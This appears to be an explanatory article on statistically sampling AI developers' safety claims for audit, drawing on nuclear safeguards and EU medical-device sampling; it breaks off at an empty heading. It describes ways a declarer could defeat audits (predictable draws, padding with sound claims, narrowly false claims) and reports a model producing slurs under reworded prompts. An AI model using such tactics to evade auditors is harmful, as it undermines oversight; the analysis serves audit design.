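# Sampling rules for verifying declared AI safety claims

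## What does it mean to verify many safety claims from a sample?

Verification by sampling means checking some of a party's claims and drawing a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors do this with invoices, and health insurers with doctors' bills. It is needed when one party makes more claims than another has the time or money to check. AI developers now put outside auditors in this position. They publish claims, such as that a model gives no serious help with cyberattacks or that its safeguards hold, and they may have to make such claims for many risks and many versions of the model. An auditor who checks a few of these claims still has to decide what to believe about the others.

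### Declared claims and how they multiply

A declared claim is a developer's statement that one item meets a stated standard, for example "variant 7 stays below the threshold for cyber risk". In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) define safety claims about the most capable models more narrowly, as published assertions about a model's safety, controllability or risk mitigation that are liable to inform governance, standards or purchasing. They distinguish these claims from measurements. A test score is a measurement, but it becomes a safety claim once the developer uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. A checker then needs to see the threshold and the reasons for it as well as the score.

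System cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release, can contain dozens of these claims. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the cards for two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found 56 safety claims covering just three domains: self-harm and mental health, violent content, and fairness. They also cite Khuu and colleagues, who identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 card alone.

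Those counts treat each model as a single thing, which it rarely is. A model variant is a version of a model that differs in its training stage, fine-tuning, compression, tools or safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that hold many variants at once, including successive training checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners and versions tuned for one customer. Changes around the model also create variants. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists new system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), new filters, new tools, and rules that route some requests to a different model. Any of these changes can alter what a user can get from the system, so a claim that is true of one variant may be false of the next. A developer who wants to cover both has to make the claim separately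 for each.

### A portfolio of 240 claims

Suppose a developer recognises 12 risk domains, including cyberattack and biological weapons, and keeps 20 model variants. For every variant in every domain, it declares that the risk stays below a threshold. These 240 claims form the developer's portfolio. The numbers are invented, but most questions about sampling become clearer with a definite list to draw from.

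Cost is one reason not to check all 240. The closest public prices are for capability tests, so they give only a rough idea. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 for each pairing of a model and a benchmark. At that price, running 240 pairings once each would cost nearly $120,000. But agents' performance varies between runs, and eight runs per pairing, which the article treats as statistically credible, would cost close to $1 million. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, but one run of a leading model on just one of those benchmarks can cost $2,829.

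These sums cover the cost of computing but not of the specialists who design the tests and read the results. The costs also recur. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that a team tests again after each change to the prompt, the model or the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The expense leaves gaps even in research datasets. The 29,923 agent runs in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) span 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are missing.

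Still, a million dollars is small next to the $50 million to $100 million that the same article on evaluation costs gives for training a leading language model, so one could reasonably ask the developer to pay it. The shortage of time is harder to fix. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled the published access periods of outside evaluators with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The list runs from three working days, for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, to about three weeks of work by the evaluation group METR on GPT-5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. An auditor with 20 business days would have to settle 12 of the 240 claims each day, and one with three days would have to settle 80. According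 to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers.

The auditor checks only some of the claims, and a good deal depends on how she picks them. She first needs a sampling frame, the complete list of items from which she draws. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something close to this for scientific papers, a "claim inventory" in which authors list each safety claim with its scope and the evidence needed to evaluate it. In the example, the frame has 240 lines, and each line must identify its variant exactly. A product name may not be enough. Abraham and Bucknall report that the developer DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" more than once, and that none of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to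 confirm that the version on offer was the version in the safety documents. If the developer leaves a twenty-first variant off the list, no sample from the list will include it, however large the sample is.

Within the frame, the 20 claims in one risk domain form a family, a group of items that the auditor treats as alike for checking, whether or not they really are. She might number the 240 lines and, once the developer has committed to them, draw 24 by lot. This is a random sample, in which chance picks the items with probabilities that she knows and the developer cannot influence. Here every claim has a one-in-ten chance of being picked. She might instead take a directed sample, choosing 24 claims because something about them suggests risk or error. Existing practice leans towards directed samples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments*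 (2025) that outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests most often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

A false claim is a declared claim that fails a proper check, whether the developer made a mistake or lied. An auditor who relies on software alone can report many failures that never happened. Moshood and colleagues used software to flag cases in which a model refused a harmful request and then seemed to comply with a reworded version. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of the 312 flagged cases. In the others, the rewording had lost the harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

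Substantiating a claim means producing evidence that lets a checker confirm it. If the developer substantiates all 24 claims in the draw, the auditor has a clean sample. If two of the 24 fail, the failure rate is one in twelve, and extrapolating that rate to the 216 unchecked claims suggests that about 18 of those are false as well. After a random draw, 18 is a reasonable best guess, though a very uncertain one because so few claims were checked. After a directed draw, it is hardly a reasonable guess, because the auditor chose claims she suspected and the ones she passed over are probably less likely to be false.

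### Finding, estimating and deterring

People often have different purposes in mind when they talk about "auditing a sample", and 24 checks that work well for one purpose can work badly for another.

An auditor may want to find at least one false claim, if there are any. This is enough when a single false claim would block a release. She can stop at the first failure, and a sample directed at the claims she suspects often works better than a random one. Her detection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one false claim, given how many there are. If one of the 240 claims is false, a random sample of 24 has a 90% chance of missing it. Detection also depends on which claims are false. A faulty cyber test might make all 20 claims in that family false, in which case an auditor who samples two claims from every family is certain to include a false one.

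A regulator might want to know what share of the claims are false, not just whether any are, so that it can compare two developers or set a penalty in proportion to the fault. To estimate that share, the auditor has to draw claims at random, because choosing the ones that look suspicious would bias the sample by an unknown amount. She also has to finish the sample even if the first claim she checks is false. She will usually need more checks, since it takes more evidence to tell a portfolio with 5% false claims from one with 10% than to show that at least one claim is false.

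Sampling can also deter developers from declaring things they have not tested. A developer tempted to do so will consider how likely the auditor is to select that claim, how likely the check is to expose it, and what happens afterwards. The sample may be small if the consequences are serious, but every part of the portfolio must have some chance of selection. If auditors re-run only surprising or near-threshold results, a developer who knows this can avoid scrutiny by placing a false claim in an unremarkable domain and reporting a result comfortably below the threshold. Including some random checks would expose such claims to selection, but it would also mean spending effort on claims that nobody has any particular reason to doubt.

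### Sampling claims and sampling prompts

So far "sample" has meant a selection from the 240 claims. Checking each claim requires a second sample, and the two are easy to confuse. To check that variant 7 stays below the cyber threshold, the auditor has to give the model tasks or prompts, and she can try only a few of those a user might type. She also has to decide how many times to repeat each one.

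The two samples serve different purposes. If she puts 100 prompts to the model for each of 24 claims, she has 2,400 answers but has still checked only 24 claims, and the other 216 remain untested. It would also be a mistake to test all 240 claims with one prompt each and announce complete coverage, because a single prompt is very weak evidence. The article on evaluation costs cites a benchmark for customer-service agents on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents must succeed consistently over eight runs.

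Moshood and colleagues show that a high refusal rate can hide failures at this lower level. Both models they tested refused more than 95% of the harmful prompts in an existing benchmark. The researchers then produced 1,836 altered versions of 97 prompts and found 19 confirmed failures, which contradicted 6 of the 9 claims that this kind of test could address. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when the request changed slightly, and did so again in four repetitions. For claims without a confirmed failure, the researchers report only that they observed no counterexample and do not call the claims verified.

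How many failures make a claim false depends on its wording. One bad answer refutes "the model never does this" but is compatible with "the model refuses 94% of such requests". In the slur example, the developer had written that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" while discussing a particular question-answering test for bias. Moshood and colleagues read those words as a general promise, and a developer could fairly object to that reading. The sensible time to settle such disputes is before the draw, when neither side knows which claims will be checked.

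### Reading, recomputing and running again

"Checked", like "sampled", can mean several things. In the shallowest kind of check, the auditor reads the documents. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to do this. In a methodology review, the auditor assesses whether a test measures what it should. In a holistic review, she follows the reasoning from the results to the conclusion about safety. A good reader can notice that a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge and reveals little about the ability to build a weapon, but she can't tell if somebody ran the quiz incorrectly, because the documents describe the procedure as the developer intended it.

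A deeper check recomputes the results from logs, which record what the model received and what it answered. The auditor rescores the answers and compares her total with the declared one. She can also find faults that a summary hides. For example, the operators of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found through their logs that one scaffold had leaked test data, and they removed the scaffold. Shared log formats make this work easier, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format so that others can compare, reproduce and reuse results. But the logs normally come from the developer, so recomputing the results will not reveal runs that the developer left out, or a test of a different variant from the one in the claim.

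The most thorough check is to rerun the evaluation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this for part of a developer's workload to confirm that the declared process took place. Rerunning a test catches execution errors that reading cannot, but it repeats any flaw in the test's design, so the reading is still necessary. It also requires access to the right variant or a nearly identical one. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one. In the running example, an auditor with access to two variants could test 24 claims, two in each of the 12 domains, but would learn nothing directly about the other 18 variants.

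The more thoroughly an auditor checks each claim, the fewer claims they can check in the same hours. An auditor might read the files on all 240 claims, recompute 60 from logs and rerun 12, and a "clean sample" would mean something different at each depth. Auditors can't always choose the depth. Of the 56 claims that Moshood and colleagues extracted, an outsider could test only 29 by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that nobody outside the company could reproduce, so a checker without inside access would have to rely on the documents and logs the developer chose to hand over.

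## How many claims must be checked, and what does a clean sample show?

Suppose the auditor checks 24 of the 240 claims and finds nothing wrong. Whether 24 checks were enough depends on how many false claims she is worried about. She needs 27 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim if 24 of the 240 are false, but 228 if only one is. Both numbers come from a formula that inspectors of factory goods and nuclear material have used for decades.

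### The chance of missing every false claim

Let N be the number of claims in the portfolio, d the number of false ones, and n the number the auditor checks. She picks at random and never picks the same claim twice. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these, C(N − d, n) contain only sound claims. Every sample is equally likely, so the probability q that she misses all the false claims is

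q = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. It is easier to understand if we consider the false claims one at a time. The sample misses the first false claim with probability (N − n)/N, the unchecked share of the portfolio. If it does, that claim fills one of the unchecked places, so the sample misses the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all d false claims. Multiplying these fractions gives q. With 24 checks on 240 claims, the sample misses a single false claim 90% of the time. If there are two false claims, it misses both 81% of the time. It misses all of them 27% of the time if there are twelve, and only 7% of the time if there are 24.

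To plan an audit, she works backwards. She decides what chance of missing everything she can accept, calls it β, and looks for the smallest n that keeps q at or below it. There is no way to solve the exact formula for n directly, so Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, has a computer search for it. But a good approximation fits on one line. The d fractions in the product are nearly equal, so one can replace each of them with the middle one. That gives

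β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d

and, after rearranging,

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2), rounded up.

For 12 false claims and β = 0.05, the first bracket is 0.221 and the second is 234.5. Their product is 51.8, so she needs 52 checks. The exact formula also gives 52.

The table shows how many checks are needed for 95% detection in the running example. It also shows how many are needed if the developer's list grows tenfold, first with the same share of false claims and then with the same number.

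| False claims among 240 | Checks needed | 2,400 claims, same share false | 2,400 claims, same number false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (10%) | 27 | 29 | 281 |
| 12 (5%) | 52 | 58 | 529 |
| 2 (0.8%) | 186 | 333 | 1,863 |
| 1 (0.4%) | 228 | 621 | 2,280 |

When false claims are common, the length of the list hardly affects how many claims must be checked. If a tenth of the claims are false, each random check has about a one-in-ten chance of finding one, whether the list has 240 claims or 2,400. The chance that 29 checks in a row find none is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Wendelberger ran this calculation for inventories of up to ten million items, and the required sample stops growing at 29 items for a 10% defect rate, 59 for 5% and 99 for 3%.

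If only one claim on the list is false, the auditor misses it exactly when it is in the part she didn't check. To bring that chance down to 5%, she can leave only 5% of the list unchecked. If two claims are false, she misses both only when both are in the unchecked part. The chance of that is roughly the square of the unchecked share, so she can leave about 22% unchecked. The term β^(1/d) in the formula is roughly the share of the list she can leave unchecked.

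A rule like "check 10% of the claims" doesn't give a fixed level of assurance. On a list of 240 claims, it has a 90% chance of finding a false claim if false claims are widespread, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. Someone must decide how many false claims would be intolerable before choosing a sample size.

### From factory lots to plutonium

The method comes from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a delivery and accepts or rejects all of it. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published the classic tables for this, *Sampling Inspection Tables*, in 1944. A user of those tables must first answer the question just raised. SQC Online's *Dodge-Romig Sampling Inspection Tables*, a calculator based on them, requires the size of the lot and the "lot tolerance percent defective", the share of bad items the buyer wants protection against. Other fields use the same arithmetic.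 The plant-health standard *ISPM No. 31*, for example, uses the hypergeometric formula for small lots and simpler approximations for large ones.

Nuclear inspection is closer to the auditor's problem, because the party making the declarations may have something to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. A plant operator declares how much material each container holds, and inspectors measure some of the containers. The IAEA's (1982) technical manual for this work gives the approximation above.

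The inspectors choose d based on the amount of material that would matter. The IAEA's glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The 1982 manual gives the example of a store with 360 containers of fuel powder, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. A thief would have to empty more than 21 containers to collect 8 kilograms, so the inspectors must check 48 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container. If each container held 8 kilograms, the thief would need to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to check 342 for the same chance of finding it.

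AI safety claims have no obvious counterpart to the 8 kilograms. A regulator might reasonably tolerate 12 false claims about minor matters in a portfolio of 240, but it could hardly tolerate 12 false claims that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons. Even one false claim of that kind may well be intolerable, in which case sampling saves very little work.

In everyday use the IAEA simplifies the formula further, to n = N(1 − β^(1/d)). Leaving out the correction (d − 1)/2 makes the samples slightly too large, which is the safe direction. In the running example, the simplified formula gives 29 checks instead of 27, and 54 instead of 52. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards. Saving three measurements can be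 worthwhile when each is expensive, but the choice of d matters much more than the choice of formula.

The manual also considers a thief who takes a little from several groups of containers. Inspectors calculate each group's sample size as if the whole theft came from that group. If the thief takes only a third of the total there, the chance of missing the theft in that group rises from β to β^(1/3), which is 37% when β is 5%. But to miss the whole theft, the inspectors must also miss the two thirds taken from other groups. These chances multiply and their exponents add up to one, so the overall chance of a miss is still β. In the manual's example of a plant with seven groups, three different ways of splitting the theft each had a 4% to 5% chance of going undetected. Treating the problem as a game between thief and inspector gave almost the same sample sizes.

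Inspectors sometimes aim for less than a 95% chance of detection. As an example of inspection intensity, the IAEA's glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting containers that are missing most of their material. The agency says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for credible assurance, along with a risk of early detection that deters states from cheating.

### Allowing one failure

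All these plans reject the portfolio at the first false claim. The safeguards manual calls this a "zero acceptance plan" and prefers it because it needs the fewest inspections. Factory inspectors often allow some defects, up to an acceptance number, which *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling* defines as the largest number of defective pieces allowed in the sample. Under one plan in a US federal rule on inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the inspector examines 500 containers and accepts the lot if she finds three defects or fewer.

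An auditor who tolerates one failure in the sample must check more claims to have the same chance of rejecting a bad portfolio. For a 95% chance of rejection when 12 of the 240 claims are false, she must find at least two of the 12, which takes 80 checks instead of the 52 needed if one failure means rejection. If 24 claims are false, she needs 43 checks instead of 27. If two are false, she must find both, which takes 234 checks instead of 186. If only one is false, she will accept the portfolio even if she checks all 240 claims.

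The lenient plan rejects fewer portfolios that are nearly sound. A developer with two false claims among 240 fails 39% of the time under the strict plan, which checks 52 claims, and 11% of the time under the lenient plan, which checks 80. A buyer of tins would prefer the lenient plan, because she expects a few dents and doesn't want to send back good deliveries. The container rule is designed on this basis, so that about 99% of lots pass when there is one defect per thousand units.

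A plan that allows one failure seems fair if checks are noisy and a typical false claim is a clerical error. But it would be odd for an auditor to find that a model exceeds its threshold for cyberattacks and still pass the portfolio because only one claim failed. The acceptance number should at most determine what she concludes about the unchecked claims, and any claim she finds to be false still needs correcting.

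### What a clean sample shows

The calculations so far have assumed a number of false claims and shown how often the auditor would catch one. After a clean sample, she has the result and wants to know how likely it is that the portfolio is sound.

People easily confuse the confidence level with the probability that the inventory is good. Wendelberger describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory states its results for the most sensitive category of material. If the sample has no defects, the laboratory states "at a 95% confidence level" that at least 97% of the inventory is good. This means that if 3% or more of the items were defective, a sample would have no defects at most 5% of the time. The probability that the inventory is good, given a clean sample, also depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand.

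Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out this second probability, which they call the predictive value of a pass. They write about summaries and descriptions that AI systems generate for digital libraries, where a reviewer can check only a few statements in each text. But their model refers only to numbers of claims, so it applies just as well to a safety portfolio. It assumes that a portfolio is either entirely sound, with prior probability p, or contains exactly d false claims. A sound portfolio always passes. An unsound one passes with probability q, the miss probability from the start of this section. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a portfolio is sound, given that it passed, is

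p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a thousand developers each declare 240 claims. Half have sound portfolios, and the other half have two false claims each. An auditor checks 36 randomly chosen claims from each portfolio. All 500 sound portfolios pass. For each of the others, the probability q that the sample misses both false claims is 204/240 × 203/239, or 0.72, so about 361 of them also pass. The predictive value of a pass is therefore 500/861, or 0.58, so a clean sample raises the auditor's confidence that a portfolio is sound from 50% to 58%.

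That is a small gain for 36 evaluations. She needs 120 clean checks to reach 0.8 and 160, two thirds of the portfolio, to reach 0.9.

The predictive value she should aim for depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak suppose that accepting a sound object brings a benefit V and that accepting an unsound one causes a loss L. Acceptance then makes sense only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9 and she needs the 160 checks. If it is 99 times, the threshold is 0.99 and she needs 216. For a claim about catastrophic risk, the loss may be far more than 99 times the benefit.

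The prior matters as much as the sample. A clean sample multiplies the odds that the portfolio is sound by 1/q, whatever those odds were. With 36 checks and two possible false claims, the multiplier is about 1.4, which raises an auditor's confidence from 90% to 93%. An auditor who starts at 10% would reach only 69% after 186 clean checks, although a sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching at least one of two false claims. The formula does not supply p, the prior probability that the portfolio is sound. An auditor might base it on the developer's past record or on other developers' results, but there may be very little evidence for a new kind of claim, and two careful people could start from quite different numbers.

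The 36 checks are much better at detecting a fault that affects many claims at once. Suppose that either the portfolio is sound or a faulty cyber test has made all 20 claims in that family false. A random sample of 36 would miss all 20 only 3% of the time, so if the auditor starts out thinking these equally likely, a clean sample makes her 97% confident that the portfolio doesn't have this fault. She can therefore be fairly sure that the developer has no fault on that scale and still know almost nothing about whether one or two claims are false. A certificate reading "36 claims checked, no failures" doesn't distinguish between large and small faults, and most readers would probably think it rules out both.

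### Padding a portfolio with sound claims

A developer can weaken an audit by declaring more true claims. Suppose it declares five variants in each of 12 domains, making 60 claims, and two are false. An auditor who checks 36 claims at random has an 84% chance of catching at least one false claim. If she initially thought it equally likely that all the claims were true or that two were false, a clean sample raises her probability that all are true from 0.5 to 0.87. Now suppose the developer adds 15 more variants per domain, and all 180 new claims are true. With the same 36 checks, her chance of catching a false claim falls to 28%, and a clean sample raises her probability that all are true only to 0.58.

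Bańka and Chudziak prove that this always happens when the number of checks and the number of false claims stay fixed. One can write q as a product with one factor for each check. The first factor is 1 − d/N, the chance that the first check lands on a sound claim. The second is 1 − d/(N − 1), since one sound claim has left the pool, and the rest follow the same pattern. As N grows, the fractions shrink, so every factor increases and so does q. (If the portfolio has fewer than n sound claims, the auditor is certain to find a false one and q is zero, so adding claims cannot lower it.) The predictive value falls as q rises because q is in its denominator. As the portfolio grows without limit, q approaches 1 and the predictive value falls back to p, its value before any checks.

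They also simulated the audits on objects built from statements in FEVEROUS, a public dataset of factual claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence. For each setting they made 1,000 sound objects and 1,000 unsound ones, and ran 20 random audits on each. With five checks and two false claims, the predictive value of a pass fell from 0.820 for objects with 10 claims to 0.532 for objects with 80. Over the same range, the share of unsound objects that passed rose from 22% to 88%. A second dataset, FEVER, gave nearly identical figures.

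More checks raised the predictive value modestly. For objects with 80 claims, five of them false, it rose from 0.550 with three checks to 0.667 with ten.

These simulations were almost certain to match the formula, because the researchers drew the claims uniformly at random and used the dataset's labels as a perfect checker, as the formula assumes. The match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of how human auditors perform or what real portfolios contain. Bańka and Chudziak make the same point about the texts they have in mind.

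The obvious defence against padding is to increase the number of checks in proportion to the number of claims. If the auditor makes 9 checks on the 60 claims and 36 on the 240, she covers 15% each time, and a clean sample has a predictive value of 0.58 in both cases. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that, with two false claims and even prior odds, a predictive value of 0.8 takes at least 5 checks on 10 claims and 40 on 80. In the running example it takes 120 on 240, which is also half. When the number of false claims is fixed, the predictive value of a clean sample therefore depends on the share of the portfolio that the auditor checks. When false claims make up a fixed share of the portfolio, it depends on the number of checks, regardless of the portfolio's size.

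The padding argument assumes that every added claim is true, but real claims about new variants presumably go wrong at some rate too. When Bańka and Chudziak let a fifth of the claims in unsound objects be false at every size, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. A constant error rate is probably closer to the truth for a developer who adds variants in the ordinary course of business, but a fixed number of false claims is the better assumption for one who knows which claims are weak and adds easy ones around them.

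The objection also points to a weakness in the model, which keeps p the same at every size, as if a list of 240 claims were as likely to be free of error as a list of 10. Suppose instead that each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false. Then the chance that all 240 are true starts at only 9%. After 36 clean checks it is 13%, because the auditor has removed the doubt about those 36 and learned nothing about the other 204. She can learn about unchecked claims from a sample only to the extent that claims share causes of failure, such as the same test, the same team or the same temptation to exaggerate. In the two-type model they do, since one false claim guarantees that the portfolio belongs to the unsound type. How far claims about AI evaluations share causes of failure is an empirical question.

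### When the draw is not random

The miss probability q assumes that every set of n claims is equally likely to be the sample. It doesn't matter why the false claims are false, or whether they cluster in one domain, as long as the draw doesn't depend on either. The formula fails if the developer can guess which claims the auditor will check, because it can then put its false claims among the others. If there are at least as many unchecked claims as false ones, the developer can hide them all and q is 1.

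The formula also no longer applies if an auditor directs her checks at suspicious claims, though this may work to her advantage. Suppose she spends all 36 checks on the 80 claims in the four domains she considers most dangerous, choosing at random within those. If both false claims are there, she has a 70% chance of catching at least one, compared with 28% for a draw from the whole list. If only one is there, she has a 45% chance of catching it. If neither is there, she has no chance, and a clean result gives her no direct evidence about the other 160 claims. The outcome now depends on the quality of her judgement, which nobody can infer from the sample size. Drawing separately from each family also changes the odds, but the auditor can still calculate them because the selection is still random.

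### When a check can be wrong

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim she selects. Detection requires both selection and identification, which the IAEA glossary treats as separate probabilities. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, and the identification probability is the chance that the measurement then reveals the defect.

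Suppose a check exposes a false claim 80% of the time. With 12 false claims in the portfolio, the auditor needs 66 checks instead of 52 to keep her 95% chance of detection. With two, she needs 233 instead of 186. With one, she can't reach 95%, because even checking all 240 claims would miss the false one a fifth of the time. More prompts or better tests for each claim will then help her more than checking additional claims.

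False claims are harder to detect if the declarer can choose how false to make them. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that inspectors treat a container as defective when their reading differs from the declared amount by more than three standard deviations of the instrument's error. For a crude instrument with a 15% error, the reading has to fall more than 45% short. By the paper's formula, if someone removes a third of a container's contents and inspectors measure that container with this instrument, they have only about a 12% chance of detecting the theft. A precise instrument would almost certainly detect it, but inspectors use precise instruments on only a few containers.

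A thief can therefore empty a few containers, which inspectors are unlikely to select but would certainly notice were empty, or take a little from many, in which case inspectors are likely to select one but may not notice the loss. Bevill and colleagues assume that he picks the number that gives him the best chance of escaping detection, and they report the detection probability for that worst case. In one example, with invented but realistic figures, a uranium plant has 1,800 cylinders in three groups. The worst-case detection probability is 11.2%, which occurs when the thief takes most of what he needs from a single cylinder in a group of 500, of which the inspectors measure 44.

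Developers have a similar choice, because a claim that a model stays below a risk threshold can be false by a wide or a narrow margin. An auditor with limited time per claim will often miss the narrow cases, so an assurance level calculated for claims that are false by a wide margin overstates the chance of finding the narrow ones.

Checks can also fail sound claims. If one check in a hundred raises a false alarm, a portfolio of sound claims has only a 20% chance of getting through 160 checks without a failure, so the zero-acceptance plan would reject four honest developers out of five. False alarms on this scale are quite likely if software does the checking, since human reviewers rejected most of the failures that Moshood and colleagues' software flagged. The auditor can allow some failures, which requires the extra checks described above, or she can re-examine each apparent failure before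 counting it. Re-examination seems better when failures are few, because checking one claim again takes less work than checking dozens more.

### When some claims matter more

Counting false claims treats them as interchangeable. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, describe the same problem in nuclear inspection. The IAEA's formula assumes that all the containers in a group hold the same amount of material, which they note is generally untrue to some extent. When one container holds much more than the others, a thief needs fewer containers than a calculation based on the average would indicate, so a sample based on that average gives less protection than intended.

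The differences are likely to be larger in a safety portfolio. A false claim that a variant gives no serious help with biological weapons could lead to many deaths, while a false claim about the tone of a customer-service variant could not. The predictive value of a pass doesn't reflect this difference, because that model counts a portfolio as unsound if any claim is false. A value of 0.9 means there is a 10% chance that something is wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether the problem is trivial or catastrophic.

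The US Department of Energy sets stricter tolerances for more sensitive material. Under the rules that Wendelberger applies, inspectors need 95% confidence of detecting a defect rate of 3% in the most sensitive category, 5% in the next, and 10% in the two lowest. The auditor could do the same with her 240 claims. Suppose she classes 40 as critical and applies the 3% standard to them and the 10% standard to the other 200. By Wendelberger's tables, she must check 38 of the critical claims and 27 of the rest, 65 in all. That is 13 more than the 52 she would need to detect a 5% rate across the whole portfolio, but a random sample of 52 would include only eight or nine of the critical claims.

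## Why do regulators check one item per family and then some more?

An auditor who checks one claim from each family will catch any fault that makes every claim in the family false, but she usually has to check more to catch a fault that affects only one or two. The European Union (EU) requires both kinds of check for medical devices. A manufacturer may sell dozens of similar devices and declares that each one meets the safety requirements, but for medium-risk devices the inspectors read the evidence on only some of them.

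### From product codes to families

EU law divides medical devices into four risk classes according to their purpose and inherent risks. According to a European Commission proposal, depending on the class, the manufacturer must involve a "notified body" before it can put the CE mark on a device. This is an independent organisation that assesses whether devices comply with the law. It audits the manufacturer's procedures for designing, making and monitoring devices (the quality management system). It also reads the file of evidence on a device (the technical documentation) for every device in the highest class, III, which includes pacemakers, and for a sample of devices in the two middle classes, IIa (such as hearing aids) and IIb (such as ventilators).

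The rules for choosing that sample are in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb and IVDR* (2019), usually called MDCG 2019-13. The group consists of member state representatives. Its guidance isn't legally binding, but notified bodies plan their work around it.

For class IIb devices, a family is a "generic device group", which the law defines loosely as a set of devices with similar intended purposes or common technology. The Coordination Group makes this definition usable by tying it to a public product list, the European Medical Device Nomenclature. Two devices belong to the same group if they share a code of one letter and six digits. There are 2,027 such codes, according to the TÜV Association's *Sampling*, slides from the German association of testing organisations. For class IIa devices, which carry less risk, a family is a broader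 "category", based on the codes authorities use to specify which kinds of device a notified body may assess. Broader families mean fewer checks, because each family needs at least one.

If manufacturers could define their own families, they would have a reason to define a few very large ones. The public codes make this harder. If a code covers devices that are too different, the notified body can also use the next finer level of the list.

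What counts as one device also depends partly on the definition used. The Coordination Group treats everything under a single Basic UDI-DI, an identifier for a product line, as one device, even if it includes several variants, models or sizes. An AI regulator that copied this definition might count several of the developer's 20 variants as one item.

### One file per family, then a percentage

The notified body makes its first checks before it issues a certificate, assessing the files of at least one class IIb device from each generic device group and at least one class IIa device from each category. If it is satisfied with these files and the quality management system, it certifies the whole range, including devices whose files it has not assessed.

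The certificate lasts up to five years, and the checks continue during that time. The notified body must assess at least one file every year. It must also assess at least one more from every family before the certificate expires, and the Coordination Group expects it to sample 15% of the devices in each family over the same period.

Team-NB (2022), the European association of notified bodies, gives the example of a manufacturer with 5 devices in one family and 45 in another. (The devices are diagnostic tests, which have their own risk classes, A to D, but nearly the same sampling rule.) The notified body reads one file from each family before certification, and these two don't count towards the percentage. For a manufacturer's first certificate, the guidance allowed a reduced rate of 5%. Rounding fractions up, the notified body then reads one more file from the small family and three more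 from the large one. That is four files in five years, so it adds a fifth file to meet the minimum of one file a year. At 15%, it would have to read seven from the large family alone.

The 15% rate has had less effect than one might expect. Van Garsse explains in *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released* that the Coordination Group changed a single footnote of the guidance in December 2024 to let notified bodies use 5% in later certificates too, until a full revision appears. Most notified bodies had used 5% in the first cycle, according to *Sampling under IVDR* (2025), a paper by MedTech Europe, the industry's European association.

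If a regulator applied this rule to the portfolio of 240 claims, an auditor would check 12 before release, one in each risk domain. At 15%, she would then check three more in each domain, for a total of 48. At 5%, she would check one more in each, for a total of 24.

Manufacturers can also add devices while a certificate is running. If a new device belongs to a family the certificate already covers, the notified body has to update its sampling plan but doesn't have to read the new file first. Van Garsse notes that this can bring new products to market significantly faster. Team-NB recommends scaling the percentage of files sampled to the time left on the certificate, so that with two years to go the notified body reads 2% of the files instead of 5%. Adding devices this way saves work, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to present a new product as part of an existing family. An AI developer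 with a new variant would have the same reason.

### Choosing a file and reading all of it

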